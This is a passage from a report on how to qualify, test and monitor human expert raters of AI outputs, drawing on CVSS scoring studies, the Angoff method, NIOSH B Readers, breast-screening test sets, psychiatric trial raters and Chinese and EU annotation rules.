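Nine months later, 59 of the same people scored two of the flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 changed level. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose ones that people find hard to score.

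Years of experience with CVSS did not predict accuracy, although an earlier study found that work experience helped. Participants scored more accurately if they consulted the official documents while scoring, or if they correctly answered questions about their content. About 30% had never read the documents. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy, so choosing better raters would probably improve accuracy less than clarifying the scoring rules.

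### Splitting a security report into parts

Suppose a model examines a PDF reader and reports a flaw that lets an attacker take over the computer. It supplies a malicious file, a patch and a severity score of 9.6 ("Critical"). A rater can open the file on an isolated machine to see whether the attack works, then apply the patch, try the file again and check that ordinary documents still open. If the attack now fails, the patch stops that file, but a slightly different one might still work.

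The severity score depends partly on two questions that divided Wunder and colleagues' participants. One is whether the attack comes over the network, because the file arrives by email, or is local, because the flaw is in a program on the victim's computer. The other is Scope. If the attack is simple, needs no account, requires the victim to open the file and gives the attacker full control, the version 3.1 formula gives these scores:

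| Type of attack | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| Network | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

The official guide scores a very similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat as a local attack with unchanged scope, which gives 7.8. About 40% of Wunder and colleagues' participants called it a network attack, and about 40% chose changed scope. Testing would not reveal the error in the model's score of 9.6, but a rater who opens the guide can correct it.

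A hospital cannot decide from the guide whether to fix this flaw before another one. The decision depends on which computers run the program, what they control and what would happen if they stopped working. A developer who wants raters to judge the model's advice about urgency has to give them those details, and should still expect some disagreement.

### Certifying lawyers and security raters

A legal certificate should name a jurisdiction and a practice area. Zhang and colleagues chose DLawBench's 25 annotators for their legal training, ability to review Chinese or English legal materials, and quality of work on a pilot task. They paid annotators the equivalent of about $25 to $40 an hour and the experts who validated the grading about $40 to $60. The pilot task is a sensible test, but being able to review legal materials in a language doesn't show that someone knows the law of a particular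 jurisdiction. A London solicitor can easily read a Texas judgment without knowing that a later statute has replaced the rule in it.

A licence to practise law helps show which jurisdiction a candidate knows, because it usually covers one country or state. It is less useful for showing which practice areas they know, since the same licence may cover both divorce and company mergers. Candidates should therefore pass a test in each practice area that the work will cover.

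Certifying every combination would be expensive, and a good lawyer can research unfamiliar law. A reasonable compromise is to let lawyers work alone only in areas where they have qualified, and to give them reference answers or the relevant legal texts in other areas. Each item should state the jurisdiction and date that apply. A certificate should lapse when the law in its area changes substantially.

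It is better to certify security raters by type of task than by job title. Reproducing an attack, finding a flaw by reading code and scoring severity require different skills. Someone who is good at one may be good at the others, but these studies did not test the same people on all three. The severity test should check whether candidates can apply the official guide and let them consult it, as they would at work. The code-reading test matters even for senior applicants, because experience did not predict who found the most flaws in the Berkeley study of code reviewers.

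Some raters also need vetting for trustworthiness. To judge whether a model's attack works, a rater may have to handle a working attack on software that people still use. A skills test cannot show whether the rater would leak or sell the attack, and it selects the people most capable of using it. Legal work can carry similar risks. In *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed requests for help with professional misconduct, including one about hiding losses from clients. The researchers had each expert rate only their own field and verified the experts' professional backgrounds, which are useful evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of honesty.

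Little published evidence exists on how well vetting works for AI raters, so the main reason to vet them is the harm they could do. At a minimum, a developer should confirm a rater's identity, check references and any relevant disciplinary record, and ask about conflicts of interest, such as a job with a company whose software the rater would attack. A high test score should not make up for a serious concern about trustworthiness.

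These checks will miss people with no record of misconduct, so developers should also limit what each rater can see and copy. Splitting the task helps limit access too. A rater who scores severity can often work from a description of the flaw, so only the rater who reproduces the attack needs the working code.

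## How should a qualifying test be built, and where should the pass mark lie?

A licence is weak evidence that someone rates AI outputs accurately, so a developer needs a test that measures rating accuracy directly. To build one, the developer defines the task, samples items from real work, gets reference answers from independent experts, pilots the items, sets a pass mark and keeps a reserve of unseen items.

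The task a test certifies people for should be defined narrowly, because people who judge one kind of case well often judge another badly. If a developer needs psychiatrists to check a chatbot's replies, for example, "mental health" is too broad to certify. A better definition is "label replies to adults who mention suicide or self-harm as safe or unsafe, using the current rubric." From this, the developer can tell which items the test needs and which work a successful candidate may do.

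### Testing knowledge and testing rating

Hui and colleagues gave their annotators a quiz of 20 multiple-choice questions on professional ethics, modelled on examinations in finance, medicine and law. Annotators needed a bachelor's degree and relevant coursework, but no licence. The pass mark was 90%, or 18 correct answers. Anyone who failed studied extra material and took the quiz again.

Annotators had to decide whether a request sought unethical help and whether a model's reply was safe. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks how to hide personal investments in companies they recommend to clients. The reply opens with "I'm not recommending it" but adds that some advisers use offshore accounts or blind trusts to avoid disclosure. Under the guidelines, this reply is unsafe because it suggests a way to break the disclosure rule. An annotator who knows the rule could still be misled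 by the disclaimer, and a multiple-choice question about the rule would not reveal that.

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested annotators' knowledge and rating skill for *D2VBench*, a benchmark of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in which values conflict. Annotators needed a master's degree and a score of at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test. They also had to label 50 examples alone and reach a kappa of 0.75 against experts' labels. The labeling test is better evidence of rating skill because it closely resembles the job.

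Kappa is an awkward pass mark, though, because it depends on the mix of items. Annotators on this project later marked items as "qualified" or "unqualified". If the 50 test examples used the same two labels and half were unqualified, a kappa of 0.75 would allow six mistakes. If only five were unqualified, the same kappa would allow at most two, and a candidate who wrongly accepted two of those five would fail. Counting each kind of mistake separately is simpler and easier to explain to candidates.

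### Choosing the items

The test items should come from real conversations and cover all the subjects in the definition. Random sampling won't supply enough unsafe replies. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a random set of 50 will contain only two or three on average. The developer can search for more, or plant errors in sound replies, as Farrow and colleagues did with medical answers. An item with a planted error also has a known reference answer.

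When a test has many dangerous items, candidates may expect danger and look harder for it, so a good score may overstate how well they will do when only one reply in 20 is unsafe. This drawback is familiar from the US test for people who examine Pap smears (cell samples from the cervix) for signs of cancer. *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), by the health agency CMS, reports a comment that the test contains more abnormal slides than ordinary work does. Hidden checks during real work can help show whether test scores overstate performance.

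Time limits can also make a test unlike the job. US law requires the test for people who read Pap smears to match normal working conditions as far as practicable. Consumer groups sued in 1993, partly because the test allowed 12 minutes per slide when the rules for everyday work allowed less than five minutes. CMS kept the slower pace after many commenters argued that the everyday limit was a maximum, not a target. An AI developer can avoid most of this problem by giving candidates the same instructions, reference materials and time that they will have at work.

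### Reference answers and piloting

Several experts should answer each item separately, and the developer should score candidates only on items where the experts agree. If three experts each have a 10% chance of being wrong on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 73% of items and be wrong on about one in 730 of those. Agreement protects much less against wrong answers if the experts all learned the same mistaken rule.

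Evidence from outside the panel can reveal mistakes that its members share. In the proficiency test for people who read Pap smears, the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR) requires at least three certified pathologists to agree on every slide. Slides that show cancer or precancer must also be confirmed by a tissue biopsy. AI developers can sometimes find comparable evidence, such as an official dosing guide, the text of a statute or the result of running an attack, but they have none for deciding whether a reply to a suicidal user is warm enough.

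An item can work badly in a test even when experts agree on the answer. Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, describe a programme that piloted slides on working readers. Three experienced specialists had agreed on every slide before the pilot, and tissue samples had confirmed the lesions. A slide passed only if at least 20 people had read it and at least 90% of them had put it in the right broad group. Among slides with high-grade lesions (the more dangerous kind), 9% of those prepared conventionally failed, as did 18% of those prepared by a newer method.

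Birdsong and colleagues want tests to exclude such slides because they can cause competent readers to fail. A developer should be careful about copying the 90% rule, because it would also remove subtle errors that many doctors miss and that raters particularly need to catch. A hard item should stay if outside evidence proves the answer and candidates who do well on the rest of the test usually get it right. If strong candidates miss it more often than weak ones, the reference answer may be wrong or the wording misleading.

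### The Angoff method

A fixed pass mark, such as 90%, doesn't adjust for how hard the items are. *Enhancing standard setting* points out that competent people may fail if the items are unusually hard, and people who aren't competent may pass if they are unusually easy. People who set medical exams often address this with the Angoff method. Each judge imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this person would get each item right. The sum of these estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the average across judges is the pass mark for the test.

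For example, a judge might expect a barely competent rater to notice a hundredfold overdose 98% of the time, a reply that ignores a stated suicide plan 90% of the time, and a dangerous drug interaction 65% of the time. The judge's pass mark for these three items is 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.65 = 2.53 out of 3, or 84%.

Judges find these estimates difficult. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, asked ten teachers to set the pass mark for a 120-question examination. The teachers had two hours of training, a shared definition of a borderline student and the class's past grades, but their pass marks still ranged from 59% to 81%, with an average of 69%. The researchers estimated the typical error of that average at 2.3 percentage points, or about one item on a 50-item test. Larger panels are more reliable. The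 reliability coefficient (maximum 1) was 0.53 for four judges and 0.85 for 20.

Five AI models that did the same exercise also averaged 69%, and their marks ranged only from 66% to 72%. They were somewhat better than the teachers at predicting which questions students would find hard. Models could therefore provide a useful second opinion, but their agreement with one another doesn't show that the mark is right. Models may also misjudge how hard it is for a human to spot a model's mistakes.

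Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels and found that about 15 judges with mixed expertise gave the most precise pass marks, unless the test was short. They could measure precision only because they had built a true pass mark into the simulation. Real tests have no such mark, and *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes setting a pass mark as policy-making more than mathematics.

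The Angoff method also suits safety work poorly because it lowers the pass mark when dangers are hard to spot. If judges think a barely competent psychiatrist would miss a certain warning sign half the time, the test will accept psychiatrists who often miss it. *Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking judges how important each item is instead of how difficult. An AI developer can go further and start from the number of mistakes that the training data or safety decision can tolerate. Angoff estimates then show whether competent raters can meet that standard. If they can't, the developer needs clearer instructions or a second rater for each item, because a lower pass mark would leave the danger in place.

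### How often does the test make the wrong decision?

A short test will pass some weak candidates and fail some strong ones by luck. If a candidate has the same chance p of getting each item right, and the results are independent, the chance of getting at least m of n items right is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table compares a rater who is right 85% of the time with one who is right 95% of the time.

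| Items | Pass mark | 85% rater passes | 95% rater fails | 85% rater passes with one retake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 40% | 8% | 65% |
| 50 | 45 | 22% | 4% | 39% |
| 50 | 46 | 11% | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 90 | 10% | 1% | 19% |

The first row has the same length and pass mark as TRIDENT's quiz. Raising the mark on a 50-item test from 45 to 46 halves the weaker rater's chance of passing but more than doubles the stronger rater's chance of failing. Doubling the length while keeping the mark at 90% reduces both errors. These are best-case figures, because real candidates often make several mistakes on the same subject, so their scores depend more on which items happen to be chosen.

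The share of weaker raters among those who pass also depends on who applies. If half the applicants answer 85% of items correctly on average and half answer 95%, about 19% of those who pass the 50-item test with a pass mark of 45 will be from the weaker group. If everyone who fails gets one retake, this rises to 28%.

An unconditional retake raises the 85% rater's chance of passing so much because it gives the rater a second chance to be lucky. The rater fails both attempts with probability 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance of passing. A third attempt raises that to 52%. The Pap smear rules in the eCFR make later attempts harder to pass by luck. A reader who fails two ten-slide tests must have further training and take a 20-slide test. If an AI developer followed a failed 50-item test with a 100-item one, the 85% rater's overall chance of passing would be 30% instead of 39%, even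 if the rater learned nothing from the training. A 95% rater would almost never fail both tests.

These figures assume that every retake uses fresh items, since candidates could otherwise remember the answers. A 50-item test with a 100-item retake needs at least 150 items, plus more for later retesting and to replace any that leak. The sets should be equally difficult, which the developer can check with pilot results. In one workshop that Birdsong and colleagues cite, three slides had the same reference answer, but only 67% of readers got one of them right, compared with 92% and 94% for the others. The developer should review the reserve items regularly, because a new guideline or court decision can make a reference answer wrong.

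The developer also has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Kassab and colleagues lowered their pass mark by one standard error of measurement, the typical amount by which luck changes a score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r) = 15.0 × √(1 − 0.91) = 4.5 percentage points

SD is the spread of the students' scores and r is the reliability of the examination. Lowering the pass mark protects students who deserve to pass but have a bad day. For raters who will label suicidal messages, there is a good argument for raising the mark instead, since a weak rater who passes could put users at risk. Strong candidates who narrowly fail can retake the test.

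### Separate marks for missed dangers and false alarms

Overall accuracy is a poor standard when unsafe replies are rare. If 5% of replies are unsafe and the test matches that rate, a candidate who marks everything as safe will score about 95%. Adding unsafe replies to the test helps but isn't enough. With 40 unsafe replies and 60 safe ones, a candidate could miss ten of the unsafe replies, raise no false alarms and still score 90%.

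The developer should therefore set two pass marks, such as missing no more than four of 40 unsafe replies and wrongly flagging no more than six of 60 safe ones. This fails candidates who mark every reply as safe as well as those who mark every reply as unsafe. A rater who catches only 80% of unsafe replies has an 8% chance of meeting the first mark, while one who catches 95% has a 5% chance of failing it. If the test had only ten unsafe replies and allowed one miss, the weaker rater's chance of passing would rise to 38% and the stronger rater's chance of failing to 9%, so the test needs plenty of unsafe replies.

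Good candidates are more likely to fail when they have to meet both marks. A rater who misjudges 5% of safe replies and 5% of unsafe replies would miss at least one mark about 8% of the time, which is a reason to offer a retake.

The right balance depends on how the developer will use the labels. A rater who raises six false alarms on 60 safe replies has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 1,000 everyday replies, 50 of them unsafe, that rate would produce 95 false alarms and at most 50 correct flags. That may be acceptable if a second expert reviews every flag. If the labels go straight into training, the model could learn to treat harmless replies as dangerous, so the developer would need a stricter pass mark.

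The Pap smear test counts false alarms and missed disease in one score, but deducts more for missed disease. A pathologist examines ten slides, worth ten points each, and needs 90% to pass. A pathologist whose only mistake is calling a normal slide high-grade loses ten points and passes with 90. One whose only mistake is calling a high-grade slide normal loses fifteen points and fails with 85.

Birdsong and colleagues see no justification for this difference and would give both mistakes zero points. But a pathologist whose set contained only one high-grade slide could then miss it and still pass. Their objection to letting a single slide decide the result is stronger. With two high-grade slides in the set, a pathologist who catches 95% of them would fail about 10% of the time just from missing at least one. CMS proposed a longer test in 2009, but the regulations still specified ten slides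 in August 2026.

### Does the test select people who think like the panel?

Scoring candidates against a panel's answers can reward them for sharing the panel's values. Suppose 40 of the 50 items have clear answers and ten depend on values, such as whether a safe but cold reply is acceptable. A careful psychiatrist who gets all 40 clear items right but disagrees with the panel on the other ten scores 40 and fails. A careless one who gets only 35 clear items right but agrees with the panel on all ten others scores 45 and passes. The people hired this way will tend to agree with one another, and the developer could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

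Training can strengthen this effect. Hao and colleagues had annotators practise repeatedly, with automatic reports on how well their labels matched, until they were consistent enough. Such practice is reasonable when annotators are judging whether a dilemma is clear and realistic, which was a large part of their work. But one of the dilemmas concerns a pesticide dealer whose products are poisoning a river and whose father and fellow dealers oppose switching to safer methods. If annotators had to match the experts on what the dealer should do, practice would teach them the experts' values.

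The best protection is to score only settled items. The panel should include experts with different outlooks, and an item should count only if they all agree on the answer and can point to the fact or rule that decides it. Hui and colleagues filtered the benchmark in a similar way, discarding any item on which three experts did not all agree. A settled item can still be difficult, for example if a wrong dose is buried in a long, otherwise excellent reply. The developer can also settle an item by writing a policy, which candidates can apply even if they disagree with it.

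Contested items can stay in the test unscored. The developer records each candidate's label and a short reason for it. A candidate who calls a reply unsafe because it is too cold to keep the user talking has a defensible view, and knowing that view may help the developer choose a panel later. A candidate who gives the same label because of a sentence that isn't in the reply has made a mistake. Candidates should also be able to challenge the scored items, since they may have noticed something the panel missed.

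If the test scores only settled items, a pass gives little evidence of how well a rater handles contested ones. Contested items could make up a substantial part of the work on a project like HealthBench, where physicians often disagreed.

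## What do existing certification schemes for human judges show?

A qualifying test measures how well someone rates on one day. Chest X-ray reading, breast screening, essay scoring and psychiatric drug trials have all certified people who then make repeated judgements for years, so these fields also show what can happen after the test. Certified judges in these fields still disagree, and in one field their judgements correlate closely with who hired them.

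### B Readers

The US occupational health institute NIOSH certifies physicians, called B Readers, to grade chest X-rays for pneumoconiosis, a group of diseases in which inhaled coal, silica or asbestos dust scars the lungs. They grade the damage by comparing a worker's X-ray with standard images from the International Labour Organization (ILO).

NIOSH's X-ray programme for coal miners began in 1970. At first, a local physician classified each X-ray, often after only a two-day seminar, and an experienced radiologist classified it again. If they disagreed, another experienced radiologist decided. Classifications still varied so much between physicians that NIOSH introduced an examination in 1976, according to Halldin, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health B Reader Certification Program*. Candidates classified 125 X-rays in six hours. From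 1987 to 2018, the average pass rate was 40.4%, although every US candidate was a licensed physician. The renewal examination used 50 X-rays and had a pass rate of 82.6%.

Candidates who failed had about twice as many false positives for small spots on the lungs as those who passed. False negatives were about 7% in both groups. The examination mostly screened out physicians who saw disease in healthy lungs, and passing it was weak evidence that a physician would miss less disease. An AI developer who publishes a single pass rate could hide the same imbalance.

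The current B Reader examination has 72 images and five parts, and candidates must pass every part. NIOSH scores answers against the ILO experts' classifications and gives partial credit for many near misses. Certification lasts five years. New candidates who fail must wait 90 days before trying again, while B Readers who fail a renewal get one immediate retake. There is no limit on attempts.

Monitoring between examinations is light. NIOSH warns that readers for the federal compensation programme might face a quality review if someone flags their classifications as possibly inaccurate. It refers complaints about individual readers to state medical boards.

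The evidence that certification works is mixed. *The NIOSH B Reader Certification Program* (1992) reported substantial variability among certified readers, but *Radiographic diagnosis of Pneumoconioses by AIR Pneumo‐trained physicians* found that certified readers performed acceptably. It compared their classifications of construction workers' X-rays with CT scans, which show the lungs in more detail. Physicians certified by AIR Pneumo, an Asian training programme, did almost as well as a NIOSH B Reader. Few of the workers had the relevant lung damage, though, so the study is a weak test of how often readers miss it.

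A demanding scheme can also run short of people. The number of US B Readers fell from 772 in 1993 to 189 in 2025, according to *Efforts to Enhance Participation in the National Institute for Occupational Safety*. Halldin and colleagues think the causes include the spread of CT scanning and the decline of dusty industries, so the examination may not be the reason. One proposed remedy is to let nurse practitioners and physician assistants take the examination, which would test whether a medical degree adds anything once a candidate has demonstrated the skill.

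### Who pays the reader?

Coal miners disabled by dust disease can claim compensation from a federal programme, and an X-ray is key evidence. The Department of Labor pays for the first classification. The miner and the employer can then hire other B Readers to classify the same X-ray, who charge $60 to $750 for about five to ten minutes' work.

Friedman, De and colleagues (2021), in *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications*, examined 63,780 classifications by 264 B Readers. They used court records and, where necessary, experts' knowledge to find out who usually hired each reader.

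| Who hired the reader in most cases | No dust disease | Simple disease | Severe disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 92.6% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Department of Labor | 58.5% | 37.4% | 4.1% |
| Miner | 24.8% | 67.2% | 8.0% |

Some readers almost always gave the same verdict. More than 50 found no disease in at least 99% of their classifications, and 18 found simple disease in at least 99% of theirs. Those 18 averaged only 23 classifications each, so a few may have reached 99% by chance, but chance cannot explain the differences in the table.

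Payment may have influenced the readers' judgement, or lawyers may have hired readers whose honest opinions already suited them or kept unfavourable classifications out of court. To help separate these explanations, Friedman and colleagues looked at readers whom employers had hired at least once. These readers found no disease in 77.2% of first classifications, which the Department of Labor paid for, and in 90.2% of later ones. The rate for readers whom miners had hired changed little, from 52.3% to 48.4%.

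The 13-point difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that payment matters. The comparison pools many readers, and those who worked mainly for employers may have supplied more of the later classifications. Employers could also have withheld later classifications that found disease. But employers have most reason to contest X-rays that the first reader called diseased, which should have made the later classifications less favourable to them.

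Either explanation should concern AI developers, because a client who can choose among certified raters can get the verdict it wants even if no rater ever changes a verdict to please it. The risk is greatest when ratings decide whether a model is safe to release, because the developer gains from a favourable answer. It is smaller for training data, since wrong labels make the developer's own product worse.

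Friedman and colleagues propose that the Department of Labor contact all readers and pay them a flat fee. The department could then add test images to the work and check each reader for bias every year. They also want readers to disclose their income from this work and the government to publish each reader's record. A developer could adapt this by having an outside body choose and pay the raters used for release decisions.

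### Breast-screening readers in Britain

British breast-screening readers are mostly radiologists and radiographers, and the radiographers typically train to master's level before they read screening mammograms. Each reader is expected to read at least 5,000 cases a year. The US minimum is 960 over two years.

High volume keeps readers in practice, but measuring how good they are still takes a long time. Screening finds cancer in roughly eight or nine women per 1,000, so a reader who examines 5,000 cases a year will see only about 40 to 45 cancers. Missing three or four more than usual in a year could easily be bad luck.

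The test sets in the PERFORMS scheme avoid this problem by including many more cancers than readers see in ordinary work. Every reader has to take part. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe the sets in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. Sets of 60 cases are issued twice a year and mix difficult cancers with normal and benign cases. The screening service also records each reader's real results, including how many cancers they find and how many women they recall for more tests.

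With these records, researchers can check whether the test predicts everyday performance, which few rater tests allow. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data*, compared test scores with three years of real results for 447 readers. They divided the readers into four groups by whether their real cancer detection and recall rates were high or low. Readers who found many cancers scored higher on the test than readers who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

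The relationship was real but weak. The published statistic, F(3, 443) = 5.61, can be converted into the share of variation in test scores that the four groups explain:

(3 × 5.61) / (3 × 5.61 + 443) = 0.037, or about 4%

Sorting readers into only four groups discards information, so the underlying relationship is probably stronger than this. *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier regional study that found a strong correlation for cancer detection. But even with well-made cases and confirmed answers, the test score seems better suited to finding readers who need help than to ranking competent ones.

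*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compared 41 readers' test results with the change in their real cancer detection rates around the year they first took part. Readers who caught more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.688), while those who correctly cleared more of the healthy cases tended to improve less (−0.528). One possible reason is that some readers simply became more willing to recall women, which finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. With 41 readers and no comparison group, the study cannot show that the test caused any improvement.

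Experience helps in this field. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) found that 59 newcomers correctly recalled 72.9% of the cases that needed it, compared with 85.9% for 726 experienced readers. Seniority predicted much less among the code reviewers and journal reviewers. A likely reason for the difference is that screening readers can learn from biopsies and later cancers whether they were right. A psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's replies usually doesn't find out what happened to the user.

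PERFORMS can also target a particular weakness. In 2021, after a rise in false alarms, its organisers responded with an optional set about features that don't need a recall. Chen and colleagues reported a significantly lower recall rate afterwards among the 317 readers who took the rounds before and after it. An AI developer could do the same for raters who flag too many harmless replies, provided it also checked that they still caught the dangerous ones.

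### Essay raters

Testing companies check essay raters much more often. At ETS, which runs the TOEFL test of English and the GRE for graduate school applicants, new raters train on the scoring guide and pass a certification test. Before each session, raters score a short set of essays that senior raters have already marked. Those whose scores differ too much from the agreed ones cannot score real essays in that session. During the session, scoring leaders reread some of each rater's work.

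A check like this takes little time and can catch a rater who is out of practice or remembers an old rubric. It is too short to measure skill precisely, so it works best in addition to a longer qualifying test.

The check shows only that raters apply the scoring guide as the senior raters do. When the SAT college entrance test introduced an essay in 2005, Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, found that longer sample essays nearly always had higher scores. The official guidance also told raters not to deduct marks for factual errors. A rater could therefore pass every check and still give a high score to an essay full of false statements. AI raters can fail in the same way, as with the medical rubrics under which a hundredfold dose error barely affected the score.

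### Raters in psychiatric drug trials

Drug trials for schizophrenia often measure success with the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS). A trained rater interviews the patient and scores 30 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). To qualify, raters usually watch a recorded interview, score it and compare their scores with an expert panel's. Trial sponsors commonly require their scores to be within one point of the panel's on about 80% of the symptoms. Long trials often repeat the training and the test, and some have experts review recordings of the raters' interviews.

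A rule like this can miss a consistent bias. A rater who scores every symptom one point too high is within one point on all 30, but gives a total 30 points above the panel's. Antipsychotic drugs typically lower the total by only about ten points more than a placebo does. If the same rater sees the patient throughout, most of the bias cancels out, because the trial measures change. If someone else does the final interview, the patient may seem to have improved by 30 points. A test for people who rate AI output that accepts near misses should therefore also limit the average difference from the reference scores.

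Recorded interviews also don't test whether candidates can ask the right questions. The interviewer on the recording has already asked them, so a candidate who would have forgotten to ask about hallucinations can still score well. A test for AI raters has the same gap if it only covers grading finished conversations but the job also includes writing prompts to expose a model's weaknesses.

Incentives can affect trained clinical raters too. Clinics usually earn money for each patient they enrol, and patients often need a minimum severity score to join a trial. In a depression trial that Kobak and colleagues reported in 2010, independent raters interviewed the patients remotely without knowing the minimum score or which visit it was. By their scores, about a third of the patients the clinics had enrolled were not ill enough to qualify. Hiding the threshold is a cheap safeguard that AI developers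 can copy, because raters do not need to know how many unsafe responses would delay a release.

### Formal rules for AI raters

China has a national standard for the people who label AI data. The country's market regulator, SAMR, published *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45674-2025, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory.

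Under the standard, the organisation that commissions or runs the labelling trains the annotators and then tests them. The test covers relevant law, the labelling rules, the software, data security and the ability to recognise safety risks. Only people who pass may work as annotators. The organisation must retest them periodically and whenever the rules change substantially, and suspend or remove those who fail.

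The standard also separates the people who label data, review labels, settle disputes and supervise the work. Nobody may both label and review on the same task. At least one reviewer has to approve every safety label, and the organisation must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail the check.

That limit suits questions with clear answers. In one of the standard's examples, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The good response explains that such a machine is physically impossible, and the bad one lists design steps. On harder material, reviewers would often reject labels because they disagree with them. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so reviewers could easily reject more than 5% of a similar batch even if everyone worked carefully.

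SAMR sets no pass mark, test length or retesting interval, and it doesn't require doctors or lawyers for medical or legal work. Assessors check what the test covers and whether working annotators have passed it, so a company with a very easy test could comply. The company that needs the labels may also run the test itself. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a companion standard on AI services, comments that it is unclear how enforceable that standard's stricter measures are.

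China also certifies individual "AI trainers", an occupation it recognised in 2020 that includes labelling data, adjusting algorithms and maintaining systems, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). The national occupational standard has five skill levels. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *上海市人工智能行业协会关于开展2026年上海市人工智能训练师项目社会化职业技能等级认定有关操作事项的通知* (2026), a notice about the city's examinations, opens the lowest three levels to people aged 16 or over who meet the entry conditions. Candidates take a theory test and a practical test on the same day. If they fail one, they have two years to retake it before their pass in the other expires.

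Cao, Zhou and Jiang reported in *AI trainer certification emerges as top-tier credential in Shanghai* that 10,900 of the city's 16,300 participants earned the AI trainer certificate in 2025. That share, about two-thirds, is much higher than for physicians taking the B Reader examination for the first time. But the certificate covers general technical work, so it is weak evidence of expert judgement. A related test for data annotators in Guangdong has the same limit. Its specification, the Guangdong Human Resources and Social Security Department's *人工智能数据标注专项职业能力考核规范*, gives 40% of the theory marks to computing, networks and basic statistics and 60% to data labelling and machine learning, which leaves none for medicine or law.

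The EU's AI Act is less specific about annotators. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their data properly, including how they annotate and label it. Providers must also describe their labelling procedures in the system's technical documentation. The Act sets no qualifications or tests for the people who label data, so a provider could document its procedures thoroughly and still use unqualified raters.

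### What can AI developers copy?

The practice of issuing narrow certificates transfers well to AI feedback, as long as developers respect the certificates' limits. In *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, six B Readers labelled X-rays for testing AI that diagnoses tuberculosis. They were well qualified because they were thoracic radiologists with at least 15 years of experience. Their certificates alone would have been weak evidence that they could recognise tuberculosis, since the B Reader examination covers dust disease. A certificate for rating AI outputs should similarly name the task and the rubric version, so that nobody reuses it for something else.

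Expiry dates would also suit certificates for AI feedback raters, but five years is too long. The ILO system changes slowly, while a developer may rewrite a rubric several times a year. A short check before each session and a full retest after any major rubric change would work better, though a retest is only possible for tasks that have answers to score against.

Keeping judges independent of the party paying them requires no reference answers, and neither does comparing their rates of judgment, which is a useful kind of monitoring. Friedman and colleagues didn't need to know which miners were ill to identify readers who almost never found disease. A developer can likewise compare how often each rater calls responses unsafe, as long as it assigns the responses at random. It can then examine the work of raters with unusual rates, though an unusual rate doesn't prove that a rater is wrong.

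The qualifying tests themselves depend most on reference answers, and the four fields get theirs from different places:

| Field | Source of the correct answer | Similar AI rating task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Biopsies and later results | Checking whether an attack on software works |
| Dust disease | Experts comparing X-rays with standard images | Grading severity against example responses |
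| Essay scoring | Senior raters applying a scoring guide | Grading against the developer's rubric |
| Psychiatric trials | An expert panel's scores for a recorded interview | Scoring a chatbot's empathy |

Only breast screening can regularly check its answers against what later happens to the patient. The other three mainly certify that a person judges as the experts do. This is still useful when many people have to apply one standard, and a developer could make its standard clearer by adapting the ILO's use of standard images. It could show raters an example response for each score beside the response they are judging. Psychiatrists who disagree about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI could then at least apply the same definition of a 2 or a 4. The developer still would not know whether those definitions protect users, and a test built on the examples could certify raters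 who consistently make the same mistake.

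## How do hidden test questions work, and when do they fail?

Raters who know they are being tested can concentrate during the test and go back to skimming afterwards. To measure how raters normally work, developers hide gold questions among the ordinary items. A gold question has a reference answer but should otherwise look like any other item, so that raters have no reason to take special care over it.

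Suppose a physician labels 200 chatbot replies a week as safe or unsafe, and ten of them are gold questions. The developer compares the physician's labels on those ten with the reference answers and uses the score to estimate the physician's accuracy on the other 190. If the score is poor, the developer can explain the missed items, require more training, discard the week's labels or remove the physician from the project.

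### Choosing and producing the questions

Much of this method comes from crowdsourcing, in which companies split simple tasks among many people online. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010), Le, Edmonds and colleagues had workers sort product search results into four categories. A phone case counted as "not matching" for the search "iphone". Workers had to get through 20 practice items, then saw five gold questions for every 20 ordinary results. When they missed a gold question, they saw the correct answer and the reason for it. Workers with low scores got a warning and lost access to the task if they did not improve.

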